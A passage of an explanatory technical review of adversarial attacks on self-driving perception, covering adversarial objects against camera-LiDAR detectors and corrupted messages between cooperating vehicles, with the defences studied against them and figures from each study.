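The defences helped almost entirely by reducing the share of missed cars, which fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, below the 5.06% for a random object on the undefended detector. False positives fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%, still well above the 4.15% for a random object. As a result, the share of successful attacks that created a false positive rose from about a quarter to about 70%.

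Training the image network to resist strange patterns does not correct the link between pixels and LiDAR points. The detector still makes an error if it attaches an accurate description of an object to a place 45 m behind it. Tu and colleagues therefore called for, but did not build, fusion methods that use 3D geometry, the surrounding scene and the time of each LiDAR measurement to decide which pixel belongs to which point.

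### Printed objects and other combined systems

The 2021 rooftop tests took place only in simulation. In the same year, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects that could escape detection by both camera and LiDAR. The attacker places such an object in the road so that the car will drive into it. The team started with a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in, and moved each vertex by up to 2 cm along each axis. They changed only the shape, which also changes how an object looks to a camera.

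Cao and colleagues attacked Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, which combine the sensors differently from MMF. One network detects objects in the image, another detects them in the LiDAR data, and fixed rules then merge the two lists. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, because no rule could then recover it. In 100 KITTI scenes with the object digitally inserted 7 m ahead, both networks missed the cone and the bench every time and the toy car at least 91% of the time.

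Their physical evidence comes from two separate tests:

- **On a real road, with LiDAR only.** The team drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR around a printed 75 cm cube. An older Apollo LiDAR network missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames, but found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99.
- **In a miniature scene, with both sensors.** After losing access to the car, the team printed a cone at 1:6.67 scale, about 15 cm high, and put it on a paper road in front of a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions. The system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20.

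The study therefore did not show a full-size printed object fooling both sensors at once. The miniature test also covered only a small range of positions, equivalent to 3–3.5 m from the car. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for an ordinary cone every time. Even with the best defence tested, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. The corresponding figure in the rooftop study was 10.82%, but the systems, attacks and training methods were too different for a direct comparison.

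Cao and colleagues left learned fusion, the kind that MMF uses, for future work. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Fusion is Not Enough* on six newer camera–LiDAR detectors, along with one camera-only detector. They changed the image with printed-style patches and left the LiDAR data untouched, so their test isolates the camera better than the rooftop experiment did. Patches on a target object cut its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. This supports the 2021 finding for detectors well beyond MMF, even though LiDAR usually contributes more than the camera to the accuracy of camera–LiDAR detectors.

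The weakness also depends on how a detector combines its camera and LiDAR inputs. When Cheng and colleagues put a patch on the road, the detector BEVFusion-PKU missed objects near it, but DeepInteraction was unaffected. To fool detectors like DeepInteraction, the attacker had to put the patch on the object itself.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues also found that cameras were the weaker input in systems that combine them with radar (*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. For the detector CRN, the strongest Gaussian blur of the camera images cut average precision by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by 3%.

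These were general disturbances such as blur, lens distortion and false radar points, and the team did not optimise an object against the detectors. The severity of blur also cannot be compared directly with that of losing 70% of the radar points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of these systems, which rely mainly on the camera and discard or give less weight to doubtful radar measurements. MMF instead adds image features to a map built from LiDAR data, so its weakness probably has a different cause. Zhou and colleagues propose that future systems estimate how reliable each sensor is at every moment and rely less on one that disagrees with the other, but they have not tested this.

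## Corrupting the messages that vehicles share

The rooftop attacks target a car's own sensors. When vehicles share what they detect, each car also relies on input from computers that someone else controls. Tu and colleagues studied this risk in the third paper, presented at ICCV in 2021. Their main target was V2VNet, a system Urtasun's group had published the year before.

### Why vehicles would share feature maps

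*V2VNet*, by Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, gives the example of a child who chases a ball into the road from behind a parked car. An approaching car cannot detect the child until very late, but a car coming the other way may have a clear view and could share what it detects.

With V2VNet, a vehicle sends the feature map from partway through its detector, a compromise between its raw point cloud and its finished bounding boxes. The point cloud is a lot of data, and every receiver would have to process it. The boxes are tiny but leave out weak evidence, such as a few LiDAR points that would be convincing only alongside another car's data.

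Each vehicle divides its last five LiDAR sweeps into cells 15.6 cm across. A neural network turns these into a bird's-eye feature map with cells about 62 cm across. Each map takes up about 10 MB, so sending ten a second would need about 800 megabits per second, but the team expected a radio link to carry about 25. A second network therefore compresses each map to about 0.02 MB, which hardly affects accuracy.

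The receiver uses the sender's position, heading and scan time to correct for the delay, then shift and rotate the map to match its own. This alignment has to be precise, because a 1° heading error misplaces a car that is 70 m away by 1.2 m, which cuts the IoU of its box to 0.39.

To combine the maps, the receiver $k$ first passes each aligned map through a small network together with its own map $h_k$. This gives a message $m_{i \to k}$ for each sender $i$. It then averages the messages and updates its own map:

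$$h_k \leftarrow \text{Update}\left(h_k,\ \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\ m_{i \to k}\right)$$

The average at each place includes only vehicles whose maps cover it. A trained network performs the update and controls how much of the new information to use. After a fixed number of rounds, the rest of the detector turns the result into boxes.

Sharing messages raised average precision (AP) at an IoU of 0.7 from 68.5 to 89.9. For vehicles that returned six or fewer LiDAR points to the receiver, AP rose by more than 60 points. Wang and colleagues had no recordings from several self-driving cars in the same traffic, so they used real traffic recordings to simulate what other vehicles' LiDARs would have recorded.

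### A small change to one message

In the 2021 attack, one participant alters its own feature map before sending it, to make the receiver miss real objects or detect ones that don't exist. The attacker replaces the original map $m$ with $m + \delta$, where every value in $\delta$ is between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

Tu and colleagues call such a message indistinguishable from a genuine one, meaning that it stays within the numerical limit. They did not test whether a trained anomaly detector could identify it. They found that random noise of the same size has no effect on object detection.

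A deliberate change does far more damage than noise because its effects add up. A map of the 200 m by 80 m area in the V2VNet tests has about 41,000 cells, each holding many values. Suppose a score were the sum of 10,000 of these values. Random changes of up to 0.1 in either direction would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 6, while changes of 0.1 all in the same direction would shift it by 1,000.

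The table gives V2VNet's AP at an IoU of 0.7 under white-box attack. The number of vehicles includes the attackers.

| | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.19 | 89.93 | 92.94 |
| One attacker | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
| Two attackers, acting separately | – | 39.02 | 64.02 |
| Two attackers, coordinated | – | 28.31 | 54.50 |
| Three attackers, acting separately | – | 24.27 | 51.58 |
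| Three attackers, coordinated | – | 12.07 | 35.13 |

With two vehicles, AP fell to 7.55, so the receiver lost even objects that its own LiDAR had recorded clearly. A car that did not share messages scored 68.5 in the V2VNet study. The two studies used different test frames, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a car would do better alone than in a group of four with one attacker.

These attacks updated $\delta$ only once per frame, which matters because a new scan arrives every tenth of a second. They relied on reusing the previous frame's changes. When Tu and colleagues treated each frame independently, AP with two vehicles fell only to 56.98.

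They also attacked a system in which several cameras, standing in for a fleet of drones, photograph objects on a table. In a two-camera setup, AP fell from 66.33 to 0.62 when an attacker controlled one of the cameras.

### Why honest vehicles weaken the attack

If a receiver simply averages the maps from $N$ vehicles, each map has a weight of $1/N$, and so does the attacker's change:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(m_1 + \dots + (m_i + \delta) + \dots + m_N\right) = \bar{m} + \frac{\delta}{N}$$

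Here $\bar{m}$ is the average of the unaltered maps. A change of 0.1 to one map shifts the average by 0.05 with two vehicles, 0.025 with four and about 0.017 with six.

Besides diluting the attack, extra honest vehicles probably help by providing more views of each object, as they do when there is no attack. AP rose from 7.55 with one attacker among two vehicles to 28.31 with two among four and 35.13 with three among six. Dilution alone doesn't explain this rise, because coordinated attackers who make up half the group can shift a simple average by 0.05 whatever the group's size.

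The protection is also probably uneven across the scene. V2VNet averages only the maps that cover a given place, so an attacker's message has more weight in places that few vehicles cover, even when the group is large. Those are often the places where a car most needs outside information.

In groups of four and six, attackers who planned their changes together lowered average precision by 10 to 16 points more than attackers who acted separately, each assuming that all the other messages were honest.

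### Attacking without the network's parameters

A transfer attack is harder on messages than on images. A pixel means the same thing to every network, but each network develops its own code for its feature maps. Suppose that $F$ turns a scan $x$ into a message and $G$ turns messages into detections. For any reversible rearrangement $A$ of the message values, a second pair of networks could use $F' = A \circ F$ and $G' = G \circ A^{-1}$:

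$$G'(F'(x)) = G(A^{-1}(A(F(x)))) = G(F(x))$$

Both pairs produce the same detections from different messages. If $A$ swaps the third and eighth values in every cell, an attack designed to change the third value on one system will change the wrong value on the other.

The results fit this explanation. With two vehicles, an attack computed on an ordinary stand-in model lowered AP only from 82.19 to 81.31. The team then trained the stand-in to produce messages that a second network could not distinguish from real, intercepted ones. This strengthened the attack, but AP still fell only to 72.45. Both stand-ins had the same design and training data as the target, an advantage a real attacker might not have.

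However, a real attacker may not need a stand-in. V2VNet works only if the vehicles encode their maps compatibly, and the simplest way to ensure this is to give every vehicle the same network. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, point out that an attacker could then inspect the copy in their own car. In such a fleet, the white-box results are more relevant than the transfer results.

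### Adversarial training and median averaging

Adversarial training worked even better against corrupted messages than against rooftop objects. With two vehicles, it raised V2VNet's AP from 7.55 to 83.44 under attack and from 82.19 to 82.60 without an attack.

The score is higher under attack than without one, so the attack no longer did any harm. The test allowed only one update per frame, so a more thorough search might still find a weakness. The camera result is somewhat reassuring, because AP recovered from 0.62 to 66.00 even though that attack used 15 updates.

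The defence also depends on how many attackers the designers expect. The table shows AP for groups of four vehicles with coordinated attackers.

| Attackers during training | No attackers | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

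Training against one attacker left a robustness gap against three, with an AP of 75.28. Training against three attackers raised this to 88.51, almost closing the gap, and lowered AP by only 0.38 points without an attack. It therefore seems sensible to train against more attackers than expected.

Adversarial training requires some knowledge of the attack. Tu and colleagues also tried changing how V2VNet combines messages, which requires no such knowledge. A median, the middle value in a sorted list, is harder for one participant to move than an average. Suppose five vehicles report 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 for the same feature. If the last vehicle raises its value to 0.64, the average rises from 0.52 to 0.54, but the median stays at 0.52.

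The table compares four ways of combining messages, with AP before and after an attack by one vehicle. The soft median is a compromise between a median and an average.

| Method | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the maps | 82.09 → 0.90 | 89.25 → 12.93 | 92.43 → 41.77 |
| V2VNet with average | 82.19 → 7.55 | 89.93 → 52.31 | 92.94 → 76.18 |
| V2VNet with median | 82.11 → 12.8 | 87.12 → 67.70 | 90.75 → 86.30 |
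| V2VNet with soft median | 82.19 → 21.53 | 89.67 → 61.37 | 92.49 → 84.99 |

With six vehicles, using the median raised AP by about 10 points under attack and lowered it by about 2 points when there was no attack. It helped little with two vehicles, because the median of two numbers is their average.

Taking the median reduces accuracy even without an attack because it ignores values that differ from the rest. A vehicle's report may differ because only that vehicle has a clear view. If one car out of five detects a child behind a parked car, the median may discard the information that made sharing worthwhile.

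### Fleets with different sensors and networks

Real fleets would probably mix manufacturers, sensors and networks. The weak transfer results of 2021 suggest that this variety might protect them, but vehicles that encode messages differently need a system to translate them, and an altered message can survive translation. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems. They prepared their attack in advance, so it took about 2 milliseconds per frame and needed no access to the receiver's detector while running.

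The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5, before and after the attack. The simulated tests mostly paired a LiDAR receiver with a camera sender. The real recordings come from vehicles and roadside units, and the results shown for them use LiDAR for both sender and receiver.

| System | How it translates messages | Simulated scenes | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Trains each sender's network to use a shared code | 86.6 → 20.0 | 74.4 → 29.0 |
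| STAMP | Uses small converter networks at both ends | 89.9 → 6.3 | 72.0 → 34.0 |
| UniTrans | Uses one general translator network | 88.2 → 12.8 | 74.6 → 8.9 |
| GenComm | Rebuilds the map from a short summary | 88.0 → 76.8 | 77.1 → 15.3 |
| CodeFilling | Replaces features with entries from a fixed list | 87.6 → 70.9 | 74.6 → 70.9 |

CodeFilling was by far the most resistant system on both datasets. Its messages can contain only entries from a fixed list, or codebook, which limits what an attacker can put in them. Attacks prepared on the other systems hardly affected it, whereas attacks prepared on either HEAL or STAMP worked almost as well on the other. GenComm resisted attacks well in simulation but not on the real recordings, and a much slower attack cut its simulated score to 36.9.

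These attackers had more freedom than those in 2021. At the setting in the table, they could change a value by up to the receiver's own value at that point or the average size of the receiver's values, whichever was larger. Random noise within this limit cut HEAL's AP from 86.6 to 74.4, whereas noise had no effect in the 2021 study. The larger drops therefore do not show that mixed fleets are more fragile than V2VNet.

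The attack also erased objects that only the receiver's own LiDAR had detected, 39% of them with HEAL and 51% with STAMP. On the real recordings, replacing the attacker's message with zeros changed AP by at most 1.1 points, so ignoring that sender would have barely affected the receiver's accuracy.

### Identifying untrustworthy senders

Several defences from 2026 are designed to identify which senders to ignore. Each depends on comparing messages with a reference assumed to be reliable, but the reference differs between defences.

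*GLST*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), assumes that the receiver's data has not been tampered with. It compares each sender's map with the group as a whole, looks more closely at places where the receiver is uncertain, and checks whether the map's overall pattern resembles the receiver's. It gives less weight to senders that do badly on these checks.

The team tested the defence against Pretend Benign, an attack that keeps altered messages looking normal. This test addresses a question left open by the 2021 limit of 0.1. With four attackers, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 67 with the defence and 9 without it. LUCIA, an earlier defence, scored 85 against one attacker but only 11 against four. It treats senders as trustworthy if their maps resemble the others, so several attackers can make one another appear trustworthy by sending similar maps.

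The attackers in these tests did not coordinate. As coordination made the 2021 attack considerably stronger, GLST's results may be optimistic.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, allow that even the receiver's own data may be false, since someone could interfere with its LiDAR. They compare each frame's detections with those from the previous frame. Normally, about 80% of the distinct boxes in two consecutive frames match, but under attack the figure rarely exceeds 30%.

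When a frame looks suspicious, the defence splits the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's combined detections against the last good frame. If there are $k$ attackers and the split is random, each has a one-in-two chance of being in a given group, so the group is free of attackers with a probability of about

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{-k}$$

If about a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers. Repeated checks identify them, because honest vehicles sometimes belong to a group that passes and attackers never should.

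With five vehicles, two of them malicious, an attack cut V2VNet's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 80.73 to 17.02, and the defence restored it to 68.93. A vehicle working alone scored 56.35, so sharing messages with the defence in place still improved detection. The defence needed 2.5 checks per frame on average, compared with about 7 for two earlier methods. In groups of five, it found every attacker and wrongly flagged at most 6% of honest vehicles.

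The method has to assume that the first frame is correct, so an attacker active from the start could corrupt the reference. It also slows down in larger groups. With 20 vehicles, it took up to 500 frames, or 50 seconds at ten frames a second, to settle on the number of attackers.

Zhang and colleagues tested a subtler attack, which moves a real car's box by up to half a metre per frame. For a car 2 m wide, a half-metre sideways shift leaves an IoU of 0.6, so a test with a threshold of 0.5 would still count the box as correct. But over several frames, the shifts can make a car in the next lane appear to be moving across.

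In a driving simulator, this caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 runs. In a second test, the attack made a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appear out of the way, and the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. Five earlier defences caught at most about 13% of these attacks when set to raise false alarms 5% of the time.

The team's own defence, PoseGuard, compares features only around objects close enough to affect the car's driving. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 58–84% of the attacks in simulated scenes and about half in real recordings. In single-frame tests, it detected only 9–15% of attacks that used a gentler version, which also moved the box less reliably.

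Defences that compare messages with the receiver's own data cannot check messages about places the receiver cannot observe. Wang and colleagues call verifying such messages the central next step.

### What message signing prevents

A digital signature lets a receiver confirm which registered sender produced a message and that nobody altered it on the way. It can stop an outsider from impersonating an honest car or changing its messages undetected, as long as the car's private key stays secret.

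Authentication does not stop a registered participant from signing a false message. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study has a valid identity and changes only its own data, so authentication does not prevent the attack. The same applies to an honest owner's car if someone has taken over its software. He and colleagues treat signing as necessary in practice but separate from the problem of false content.

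Signing could still support the other defences. If each car can register only one identity, an attacker cannot easily pose as several vehicles, and a receiver that has identified a malicious sender can continue to ignore it.

Secure hardware could go further by certifying that a car is running unmodified software, though Zhang and colleagues note that every vehicle would need dedicated components. Even then, if an object on a vehicle's roof caused an unmodified car's LiDAR to miss that vehicle, the car would send a correctly signed and certified message with the same error.
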